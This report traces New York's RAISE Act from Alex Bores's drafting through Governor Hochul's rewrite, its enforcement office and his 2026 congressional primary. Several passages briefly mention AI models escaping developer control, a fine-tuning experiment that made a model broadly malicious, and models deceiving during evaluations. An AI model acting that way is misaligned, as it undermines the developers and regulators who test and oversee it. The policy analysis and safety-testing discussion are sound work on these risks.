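Bores wrote the first draft of the RAISE Act in August 2024, while SB 1047 was still before the California legislature. He sent it to the major AI developers, collected their line-by-line changes, and sent out a second version in December. He told Labenz that five or six laboratories had seen each draft. FastDemocracy's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025) records that he introduced the bill on March 5. Two rounds of amendments followed, in May and June.

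Bores said he had accepted about 95 percent of the public criticism of SB 1047 and about 90 percent of the changes the industry sent him. Those are his own estimates, and nobody has published the marked-up drafts. But the bill does avoid several of the disputes over SB 1047. According to *A New York legislator wants to pick up the pieces*, an MIT Technology Review article that describes an unpublished draft, Bores left out SB 1047's new state board, public computing cluster and shutdown requirement. He kept safety plans, outside audits and whistleblower protection.

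Bores told Labenz that he shared a group text with sponsors of similar bills in about six states, where they discussed how to keep their rules consistent. In MIT Technology Review, Wiener's advice to his New York colleagues was "Buckle up and get ready."

Both houses in New York must pass the same text, so Bores needed a sponsor in the Senate. Andrew Gounardes, a Democrat from Brooklyn, introduced the bill there on March 27 and led it to passage. By his own account, Bores handled the drafts and the talks with laboratories. He also defended the bill's details in the Assembly. Gounardes made a simpler case to the public. In a statement published by the New York State Senate, he asked parents whether they would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags.

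Bores gave up two important parts of the bill before it passed. In the spring he had told Labenz that outside audits were "really core to the bill" and whistleblower protections "extremely core." Both are in an earlier version on the New York State Senate's website but not in the final version. That earlier version would also have let courts hold affiliated companies responsible if a developer had arranged its corporate structure to avoid liability. After the vote, Bores discussed how amendments had curtailed the bill, according to Capitol Pressroom's *Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025).

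| | SB 1047, as sent to Newsom | RAISE Act before the final amendments | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New state board | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown requirement | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releases that pose unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Every year | None |
| New whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, including contractors | None |
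| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million, then $30 million |

The RAISE Act's fixed penalties matter more as models get more expensive to train. For a model that took $100 million in computing power to train, the maximum first fine was $10 million under both bills. For a $1 billion model, it could have reached $100 million under SB 1047 but would have stayed at $10 million under the RAISE Act.

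### The text that passed

The final version is five pages long, and more than half of it is definitions. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defines a frontier model using the same thresholds as SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. The cost covers only the final training run, at average market prices. A large developer is a company that has trained at least one such model and spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Universities doing academic research are exempt.

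A second definition covers distillation, in which a developer uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. If the large model is a frontier model and the distillation costs more than $5 million, the smaller model is a frontier model too. Bores told Labenz that he added this largely because of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models had surprised the industry that winter. A company could become a large developer without training a very large model, for example by distilling 17 models at $6 million each.

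The bill defines critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A cyberattack that a human hacker directs with a model's help would not count, however destructive. Bores said that cyber risk was largely already here and that "maybe that ship has sailed."

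Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer must write a safety and security protocol, publish it with limited redactions, and put appropriate safeguards in place. The protocol must describe how the company tests for dangerous abilities, including whether the model could escape the company's control. The company must keep records of its tests that are detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. It may not deploy the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Deployment includes using a model inside the company, but not training or evaluating it.

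A developer has to report a safety incident to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Stolen weights, a serious failure of controls, unauthorized use and a model acting without a user's request can all qualify, even if nobody is hurt, but only if they give demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under this definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which California's law did not require it to report.

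Only the attorney general can enforce the bill, by seeking penalties or a court order. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* called it primarily a transparency bill. That describes most of its text, but its ban on unreasonably risky releases goes further than anything in SB 53.

### A worked example

If a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and the final run costs $120 million at market prices, the model qualifies as a frontier model and the company becomes a large developer. If cheaper computing had cut the cost of the same run to $90 million, the company would have had no duties under the bill, although the model would have been just as capable. The bill's coverage could therefore shrink as prices fall, unless companies keep spending more.

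The company publishes its protocol and runs the tests. It finds that the model can give a novice useful help in making a pathogen, so it trains the model to refuse such requests, adds filters and tests again. The company may release the model if the remaining risk is reasonable. Publishing an honest account of an unreasonable risk does not make the release legal.

Six months later, at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the company's engineers confirm that an intruder has copied the weights. Whoever has them can strip out the safeguards, so the theft is evidence that a biological attack has become more likely. The company has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to report the date of the incident, why it qualifies and a short description of it. The company doesn't need to know who the intruder was or how the theft happened. If it fails to report, the attorney general can seek up to $10 million for a first violation.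 If the model had no dangerous abilities, the company could reasonably decide that it didn't have to report the theft.

### Votes and supporters

The legislature passed the bill on June 12, 2025, by 119 votes to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate. Every Assembly Democrat who voted supported it, while Assembly Republicans split 24 to 22 in favor. All 21 Republican senators who voted supported it, and only one Democrat voted against it. Gounardes's co-sponsors ranged from the democratic socialists Jabari Brisport and Julia Salazar to the Republicans George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo.

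Bores told Tech Brew that his supporters included two of the "godfathers of AI," other academics, and some venture capital firms and New York startups. The two sponsors' joint release, published by the New York State Senate, cited a warning about AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control from the International AI Safety Report, which experts from 30 countries oversee. *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) reported that 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the bill in a June 2025 poll. As with SB 1047, probably few of them had heard of the bill before a pollster described it.

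### Objections and replies

Andreessen Horowitz circulated a memo against the bill before the votes, and Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress called the bill an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups. Her claim was badly exaggerated, because a startup that had not spent $100 million on training frontier models would have had no duties under the bill. Bores estimated that it would cover fewer than ten companies, or perhaps slightly more. He also liked to cite an opponent's estimate, made in a memo, that compliance would take one full-time employee.

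Labenz supported the bill but raised better objections. He asked how a company could know in advance which risks a court would find unreasonable, when even specialists disagree about how to test a model's full abilities. Bores admitted that the short answer was "totally unsatisfying". He said that the law often relies on what a reasonable person would do, and that a more specific rule would soon be out of date. He added that companies would largely be evaluating their own models, and that the ban was meant for companies whose own tests revealed a danger. But under the bill's text, a company whose poor tests missed the danger could also break the law by releasing the model. This makes sense as policy, because otherwise a company could protect itself by testing badly, but it means Bores's reassurance was incomplete.

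Open models were as difficult for Bores as they had been for Wiener. Labenz raised the same problem, that safeguards can be removed from open models, and described an experiment in which about $25 of further training on insecure code made an OpenAI model broadly malicious. Bores replied that the bill treated open and closed models alike. He asked whether critics thought any ability, such as giving detailed help with a biological weapon, was too dangerous to release. Anyone who said yes had accepted that the risk needed to be assessed, and the bill let companies assess it themselves.

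That reply is strong in principle, but treating open and closed models alike is still harder on companies that publish their weights. Bores said he did not want to shut down open development and would amend the law if that began to happen. The final text also helped these companies a little by holding a developer responsible for harm that someone else inflicted only if the developer's own actions were a substantial factor, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and reasonable measures could have prevented it.

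Industry groups also warned that 50 states would write 50 different laws. Bores agreed that a federal law would be better and invited members of Congress to copy his bill. He told Tech Brew that Congress had passed 27 laws in 2023 while New York had passed 774, so a state could correct its mistakes much faster. When he spoke to Labenz, no state had a frontier safety law, so he argued that his bill had nothing to conflict with yet. That argument weakened in September, when Newsom signed SB 53.

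Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told MIT Technology Review that the focus on catastrophes left out the surveillance and injury of workers and the strain that data centers put on power grids. Bores correctly answered that he had other bills for present harms, but only the RAISE Act got national attention.

### What technical knowledge changed

Bores's training shows most clearly in the definitions. The draft that MIT Technology Review saw counted only very large training runs, so a company could have avoided it by distilling someone else's model. Bores closed this gap within months of DeepSeek's success. He also made a good choice in covering models that companies use only internally, since he expected more of the danger to come from them. He could discuss a laboratory's proposed changes directly with its staff, and he knew from his career how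 companies comply with rules. He compared the audits he wanted to SOC 2, a security review that AI companies already demand of their suppliers.

But most of the RAISE Act's structure came from SB 1047, whose author had no technical training. The largest cuts were political, and knowing how a model works did not help Bores keep the audits. He also repeatedly misstated the bill's threshold to Labenz as 10^26 parameters, or weights, when the bill counts training operations.

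It is harder to show that Bores's expertise won votes. In the Assembly debate he answered questions for about 90 minutes. Jake Blumencranz, a Republican, asked whether a model that brought down a plane with 87 passengers would fall short of the bill's threshold of 100. Bores said that existing law dealt with harm after it happened, and that the threshold was meant to show developers which extreme cases to plan for. Another Republican, Brian Maher, asked whether sorting names in a spreadsheet could lead to penalties for discrimination. Bores explained that a spreadsheet was not a frontier model and that the bill did not deal with discrimination. He sounded well prepared, but most members had probably made up their minds. Republicans in the Assembly split almost evenly, while those in the Senate, where he did not speak, all voted yes. His fluency may have mattered more earlier, by reassuring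 Democrats who did not feel qualified to judge the bill.

The RAISE Act changed Bores's reputation. When he ran for Congress in autumn 2025, he argued that the Democrats in the race would vote alike on most subjects, but that his knowledge of AI would let him start legislation the others would not. Leading the Future made him its first target that November, before Hochul had decided whether to sign the bill. He lost the primary the following June, but three months later Gioino (2026) still interviewed him about the Democratic Party's position on AI in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*. After the Hugging Face attack, he joined Wiener and Daniel Didech, an Illinois legislator, in asking companies for an independently verified agreement to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, according to the California State Senate's *Bores, Didech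 and Wiener propose independently verified agreement*.

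## The RAISE Act and the bargain with Governor Hochul

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not have to decide on it for almost six months. A governor's deadline starts only when the bill is delivered, and *RTFB the RAISE Act* warned at the time that delivery can come as late as half a year after passage. She then has ten days, excluding Sundays, or 30 if the legislature is out of session. If she had ignored the bill until the end of the year, it would have died in a pocket veto, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul called for the bill on Monday, December 8, which gave her until Friday, December 19, to decide.

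### How a governor rewrites a passed bill

A New York governor can send a bill's sponsors a marked-up copy, known as a redline, and make her signature depend on a chapter amendment that adopts the changes. The American Prospect's David Dayen called this a form of line-item veto, the power to strike out parts of a bill. It is weaker than a true line-item veto because the legislature has to agree, but broader because the governor can propose new text.

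The offer works because Hochul can veto the bill if the sponsors refuse. In the week she signed the RAISE Act, she signed 73 bills and vetoed 49, according to WRVO's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence as Gov. Hochul signs stack* (2025). She vetoed two in five, so sponsors had good reason to take a redline seriously.

Sponsors have less leverage than the governor. More than two-thirds of each house had voted for the RAISE Act, enough to override a veto, but the legislature last overrode one in 2006, according to City & State. A sponsor can more realistically threaten to refuse the deal and make the governor veto a popular bill in public. That threat gave sponsors some leverage over Hochul, who faced reelection in 2026. A sponsor can concede narrower definitions, lower fines or a later start date. The legislative leaders also have to accept any deal, because they decide whether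 the amendment gets a vote.

### A summer of lobbying

During the long wait for Hochul's decision, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress asked her to veto the bill. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Intel, had written to legislators in June, calling the bill "unworkable," according to *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*.

The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, was the largest known spender in the lobbying over the RAISE Act. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that the group had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Google showed the group's ads about the RAISE Act more than six million times. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor,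 said he had not seen such intense lobbying since social media companies fought his child safety bill two years earlier.

These sums are small compared with the super PAC money in the congressional races. In October, people close to the bill still told Transformer that a veto was unlikely. They were more worried that Hochul would weaken it. Newsom had just signed SB 53, so the industry could now ask her to copy California's law, which would be easier to grant than a veto. Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, the city's technology trade group, argued that if New York did so, the two states would in effect create a national standard.

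Both sides also raised money for Hochul's campaign. Dayen reported that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, a donor to Leading the Future, had recently held fundraisers for her. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports that Alex Bores held one too, which raised $250,000. Some of Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul had let the bill sit to collect as much as possible from each side. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, replied that donations have no impact on government decisions.

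### The redline

On December 9, Hochul's office sent back the RAISE Act with its whole text crossed out and replaced by a nearly word-for-word copy of California's SB 53. City & State obtained the draft and reported in *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) that the governor presented it as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. City & State also reported that legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy and that a veto looked likely.

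The rewrite removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and replaced the bill's spending test with SB 53's revenue test. It also cut the maximum fines and gave companies 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours. It dropped the rule on distilled models, which Bores had added with China's DeepSeek in mind. "They just let China off the hook," one person who had seen the document told Lapowsky.

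Another of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing this version and vetoing the bill. The largest developers already had to comply with SB 53 in California, so a copy would mainly have let New York's attorney general punish violations too. A second enforcer would have helped somewhat, since California had not yet shown that it would use its own law. But that was a small gain from a bill that the sponsors had written to go further.

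Hochul's reasons are harder to establish. One source guessed that Leading the Future had "scared her." The super PAC had launched an ad against Bores and his bill that week, months before his primary, and the timing suggested the ad was partly aimed at the governor. But the redline went further than Tech:NYC had asked. According to Lapowsky's sources, the trade group had told legislators that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. If Hochul had only been doing what lobbyists asked, she would probably have kept that wording. She may have wanted a text that another Democratic governor had already defended and that companies had already agreed to follow.

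Hochul's official reason, given in the approval memorandum she later issued, was that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is a fair description of the release ban, which depended on what a court would find unreasonable. It does not explain the lower fines or the longer deadline, because the bill's original fines and deadline were already specific.

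### Parents, researchers and sponsors

Field reported in *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill* that more than 150 parents wrote to Hochul on December 12, asking her to sign the bill without changes. They called it "minimalist guardrails." Mary Rodee, a parent who lobbied Hochul, had lost her teenage son to suicide in 2021 after an online extortion scam. WRVO's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill to mirror* (2025) reports that Rodee asked why technology companies get to fight safety rules at all.

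The RAISE Act would have done nothing about such scams, which fall far below its threshold for critical harm. The parents had seen what happened when legislators waited to act on social media, and they were applying that lesson to a different danger. They were still valuable allies because Hochul advertised her record on protecting children and would not want to refuse them.

Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers also backed the bill, as did labor groups and some investors. Bores defended the release ban by comparing AI developers to the tobacco companies, which knew that cigarettes caused cancer and kept selling them. Gounardes attacked the rewrite on X, writing that New York could lead on AI safety or "cave to the pressure of the same Big Tech and VC bullies" behind President Trump's effort to block state laws, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure after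 NY Gov Hochul severely*.

### Trump's executive order

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, in the middle of the talks. An executive order cannot cancel a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The order instead set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and gave the Federal Trade Commission a role in the effort, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes.

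Hochul sent the redline two days before Trump signed the order, so the order did not cause it, although he had already announced that he would sign one. Hochul told reporters on December 8 that it would be "devastating" if Washington took away governors' power to protect their citizens. She also acknowledged that the order had become a factor in her decision.

Trump's opposition gave Hochul reasons both to match California's law and to go beyond it. His main complaint was that companies faced a patchwork of conflicting rules, a complaint that would be much weaker if two large states had the same rules. This favored the California text. But a veto, or a law that added nothing, would have let critics say that a Democratic governor had done Trump's work for him, as Gounardes was already saying. Hochul signed a law close to California's but visibly stronger, which fit both pressures.

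### The deal

Hochul and the legislative leaders reached agreement by the December 19 deadline, and she signed the original bill that day on condition that the legislature replace it. The final column below follows the text of the replacement, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The middle column relies on press accounts of the redline, which Hochul's office did not publish.

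| | Bill as passed, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing; distilled models above $5 million | SB 53's definition; no rule on distillation | More than 10^26 operations, at any cost; no rule on distillation |
| Companies with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on training frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
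| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| What counts as an incident | Evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | In most cases, only actual harm | In most cases, only actual harm |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
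| New state office | None | None in SB 53, its model | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Effective date | 90 days after becoming law | Not reported | January 1, 2027 |

For a few months the legislature had more leverage than Hochul, because the original bill was now law and would have stayed law if legislators had never passed the amendment. They kept their word, probably because they need the governor's signature on hundreds of other bills, but they were slow. The original bill was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, ninety days after December 19. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* records that the Assembly passed the amendment on March 11 and that it reached Hochul on March 20. She signed it a week later. On paper, the version with the release ban and the $30 million fines was in force in New York for eight days.

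### Who won each point

Hochul won the argument over which companies the law covers. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. People believe the company is training very large models, but it sells no products. The original bill would have covered it fully once its training costs passed $100 million. Under the final law, such a company must report critical incidents and publish a few basic facts about any model it releases. But the attorney general can seek fines only from large developers, so the company could ignore even those duties without risking such a fine.

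The final law has no cost test for models, which makes it slightly broader in one respect that neither side advertised. A company with enough revenue must still comply when computing gets cheaper. Computing used for later fine-tuning also counts toward the threshold.

Hochul also got the release ban removed. The final law provides only for fines and no longer lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a release, a change that may matter as much as the loss of the ban. It does not make developers liable for cyberattacks that their models enable, although Bloomberg Government reported that it would. A company breaks the law by failing to publish or file a required document, making false statements, failing to report an incident or ignoring its own safety framework.

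The sponsors' best-known victory was the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The clock starts when a company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the company can't delay by prolonging its investigation. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) called the deadline a significant reversal by the governor. But the deadline applies to a much shorter list of events than the legislature had passed. The original bill required a company to tell the state if an intruder copied a dangerous model's weights, while the final law requires a report only if somebody then dies or gets hurt.

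The final law also shares California's exception for deception during certain evaluations, so New York would have had the same trouble as California in demanding a report on the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. The law's fast deadline applies only to incidents that a company has to report.

Two wording changes favored the sponsors. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, whereas SB 53 requires them to describe only how they approach it. This makes it harder to comply with vague statements. Fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million, compared with Hochul's figure of $1 million and the sponsors' $30 million.

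The new office was probably the sponsors' most important gain. Large developers have to register with it every two years, name their main owners and pay a share of its costs. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, about what a company at the revenue threshold takes in every minute. The office can't turn a company away because its models are dangerous, so registration is not a license. But the office can write rules, and the act specifically allows it to consider new reporting and publication requirements, such as more information after an incident. California's agencies can't do this under SB 53. How useful this power is depends on the governor, who chooses the head of the Department of Financial Services.

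### How each side described it

Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country." The RAISE Act is the strongest on deadlines, repeat fines and rulemaking, but it lacks whistleblower protections like those in SB 53. The sponsors had given those up before the bill reached Hochul. Bores was more careful, saying the deal had proved that SB 53 was "merely a first step" and not the ceiling that some in the industry wanted.

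Describing the law on X, Hochul wrote that the federal government did not care about protecting people from AI and that she did. In her official statement, quoted by Government Technology, she said the law built on California's and created a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states."

Tech:NYC (2025) called the second of these, the alignment with California, a positive step toward reducing the patchwork and thanked the governor. OpenAI and Anthropic also expressed support. Leading the Future came to support the final version but kept spending against the legislator who had led the bill.

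### Setting up enforcement

The state has spent 2026 setting up its new AI oversight office, called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. In September Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Bores and Gounardes stood beside her at the news conference. She called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions" and said the state could look into a kill switch for AI systems.

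DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1, 2027, to sign up. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, led by Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), James was still hiring staff for it. Her office had also publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous or illegal AI development. The portal partly makes up for the missing whistleblower provision, but it cannot protect workers from being fired.

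New York is also gaining some ability to check companies' claims itself. *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026) describes a state center that will test frontier models independently and train safety specialists. Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and other donors gave $30 million for it. The RAISE Act does not require companies to give the center their unreleased models, so the center may have to rely on their cooperation.

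The public will learn little from the incident reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. DIGIT's first annual summary is due in January 2028. Other governments could learn more, because the act lets the office share reports with them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending the reports to other states over a secure system that financial regulators already use.

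Hochul has since called for more AI regulation. In late November she signed a five-year moratorium on toys with AI chatbots, and she said that AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address, according to *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* (Wilson, 2026).

### Hochul's method and Newsom's

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, asked experts for a study and signed a new bill, SB 53, a year later. Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act in ten days and signed it, but this did not bring rules into force any sooner. SB 53 took effect 16 months after California's legislature passed SB 1047, while the RAISE Act will take effect more than 18 months after New York's legislature passed it, because the deal pushed back the start date.

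California's process was also more open than New York's. Newsom's working group published its reasoning, while New Yorkers learned from leaks what Hochul wanted. The difference is smaller than it looks, though, because Wiener also made his last concessions on SB 53 in a hurry.

Hochul's method left Bores and Gounardes with a somewhat stronger law than Wiener's, and they never had to start again. Newsom's veto ended Wiener's bill in September 2024, and Wiener could not have known then that the governor's experts would end up helping him. The New York sponsors had also asked for less. They had given up audits before the vote, so they had fewer large provisions left to lose.

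The sponsors owed part of the result to Wiener. Hochul's opening offer was SB 53, and everything they won was added to it. If California had not acted first, her alternative to the RAISE Act might have been a much thinner bill or a veto. Both governors struck out the power to stop a dangerous release, and restoring it would take a new law in either state. But New York can ask companies for more information by regulation, while California would need another law.

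## Alex Bores's 2026 congressional primary

Jerry Nadler, a Democrat who had served in the House since 1992, announced in September 2025 that he would retire. His district, New York's 12th, runs north through Manhattan from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per person of any district in the country, according to WYSU (2026). Strauss (2026) noted in *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat* that it is also the country's most Jewish district. Nadler had won more than 80 percent of the vote in 2024, so the winner of the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, was almost certain to go to Congress.

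Nearly a dozen Democrats ran. Micah Lasher, a first-term assemblyman from the Upper West Side, had worked for Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and all three backed him. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, had a large social media following. George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican, ran on removing President Trump from office. Several large unions backed Bores, as did Carolyn Maloney, who had represented much of the East Side in Congress until Nadler beat her in 2022.

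The candidates agreed on most subjects. Bores could not name a policy on which he and Lasher differed when an interviewer asked. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centers, according to Axios. Democrats who wanted AI regulation could therefore vote for either man, so the race is better evidence of what happens to a legislator who leads such a bill than of whether voters punish support for regulation.

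### Leading the Future's first target

In November 2025, while the RAISE Act was awaiting Hochul's decision, the super PAC Leading the Future announced that it would try to defeat Bores. It later supported the law she signed but kept opposing him, largely because he had pushed for a stronger version, according to a CNBC article on Rep. Lieu's office website. Alyssa Cass, a strategist for Bores, told Janssen that the group wanted members of Congress to see "complete political destruction" as the consequence of regulating AI.

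Bores was also a convenient target. He had no seat in Congress to defend, and a primary with a small electorate would decide the race. Scott Wiener was the other obvious choice, but he led his own race from the start and would have been harder to beat.

Bores tried to use the attention to his advantage. In November he thanked the super PAC for its "partnership" in raising the issue of AI regulation, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026).

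### The money

Groups supporting Bores spent $19.26 million and Leading the Future spent $8.15 million against him, according to the federal data in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Rogelberg reported that Bloomberg contributed another $10 million to support Lasher. Gioino put total outside money above $40 million, the most for any House primary of the cycle.

The early June figures below come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

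| Source of money | Position | Spent by early June | Final or promised amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Against Bores | $4.17 million | $8.15 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | For Bores | $3.01 million | About $13 million, by estimate |
| You Can Push Back (Chris Larsen) | For Bores | $1.90 million | $3.5 million promised |
| Dream NYC | For Bores | $0.58 million | No separate final figure |
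| Guardrails Alliance | For Bores | Not listed | $250,000 promised |
| Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | Not listed | About $10 million |

Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, promised $3.5 million on top of the Anthropic-linked groups' spending, according to Fortune (2026). The Guardrails Alliance, made up mostly of unions and technology workers, entered late to offer voters an alternative to the corporate groups, according to AIChief.

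Some accounts say Jobs and Democracy PAC alone spent $13.1 million on Bores, which is consistent with the $19.26 million total for several committees. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that between April and June the PAC received $3.3 million from its sister super PAC and nearly $10 million from Public First Action, the parent nonprofit. It had $1.3 million left at the end of June. It could have spent that much on Bores only if nearly all of its money that spring went to his race. The remaining $6 million or so is about what Larsen's promise and the smaller groups would account for.

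Each side gave a higher figure for the other's spending. Leading the Future told Janssen that Anthropic and its allies had spent $21 million through five "dark-money super PACs." The "dark-money" label is partly fair because Public First Action, which supplied much of the money, does not disclose its donors. After losing, Bores said a handful of oligarchs had spent more than $10 million to make an example of the race. His campaign had said Leading the Future pledged that amount, but the group's reported spending was nearly $2 million lower.

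Leading the Future spent unopposed at first. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reports that it had spent $1.1 million by February 19, when Public First's Democratic arm entered the race with $450,000. Bores's allies caught up only in the spring. The FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) for Jobs and Democracy PAC shows a running total of $3.9 million on June 5, and the FEC report for Think Big shows about $6.5 million three days later. About 70 percent of the money for Bores arrived in the last three weeks, when many voters had already heard a lot about him.

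Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic bought the ads itself, though news coverage often described the contest as one between the two. Employees of both companies donated to Bores's campaign. Transformer lists 56 donations from Anthropic employees, worth $186,000, and 21 from OpenAI employees, worth $57,500.

### The attack ads

In its first ad, in December 2025, Think Big argued that laws such as the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules," WYSU reported. The group spent nearly $120,000 to air the ad, then switched to topics other than AI policy.

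In January Think Big spent $326,000 on an ad about Bores's years at Palantir and the company's work for ICE, the immigration agency. The ad said he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars by "building and selling the tech for ICE" and powering its deportations. Many Manhattan Democrats would have found this far more damaging than a complaint about state regulation. Federal agents had recently killed two people in Minneapolis, and Lasher had gone there to protest.

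Bores's lawyers sent letters to Think Big and the television stations calling the ad false and defamatory and demanding that they stop running it. His campaign repeated that he had never worked on Palantir's ICE contract. It also said that a database system named in a 2018 patent of his had helped the Justice Department read banks' loan records, and that Palantir had not used it for ICE. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future did not withdraw the charge, and told City & State that Bores should disclose everything he had done at Palantir and how much it had paid him.

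The ad claimed more than anyone has shown. It could fairly have said that Bores worked for years at a company that helped ICE, and that he stayed after this became public. That would still have hurt him in Manhattan. The attack was also odd coming from Leading the Future, since one of its donors was Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder and Trump supporter. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to the network's Republican arm, which was not paying for ads against Bores.

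Later material linked Bores's campaign to associates of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud in 2023, according to BeInCrypto. By June, Think Big, which was funded by AI investors, was calling Bores "bought and sold" by corporate interests. Bores also had wealthy AI backers by then.

Anonymous social media accounts also caused a dispute. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and the Midas Project tied a network of offensive accounts to people connected with Leading the Future, according to Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*. One account, named "John Doomer" after a mocking word for people who fear an AI catastrophe, answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911," Obsolete reported. Such posts could make supporters of AI safety look violent.

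The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, says that Leading the Future funded the accounts, but it describes a link only to people connected with Leading the Future. The accounts were also part of a national argument about AI, and there is little sign that many voters in the district saw them.

### Bores's backers become the issue

The four leading candidates debated on local television on June 4 (Izaguirre, 2026, *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*). Lasher quickly accused Bores of telling voters "half the story" by talking about the AI company trying to defeat him but not about Anthropic or the cryptocurrency billionaire spending $3.5 million to elect him. Schlossberg called Bores's AI rules "a dream come true" for technology companies, saying they would give the companies too much control.

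"With friends like these, who needs Republicans?" Bores replied. He accused his rivals of repeating disinformation from Trump's side.

The broadcast then cut to five commercials, three of them about Bores. Think Big paid for one. Another supported Bores and featured a robotic voice that introduced itself as an AI super PAC funded by Trump's megadonors to destroy him. The third presented him as a champion of the working class.

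Bores had argued that the AI industry was attacking him because he had regulated it, so a vote for him was a vote against the industry. Lasher's reply was effective because voters could dislike every AI company and still vote for Lasher, who shared Bores's position and had no large AI group behind him.

### The result

Lasher won with 41,940 votes (38.9 percent). Bores received 37,637 (34.9 percent), and Schlossberg came third with 10.9 percent. Outside money for Bores came to about $512 per vote he received. Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead.

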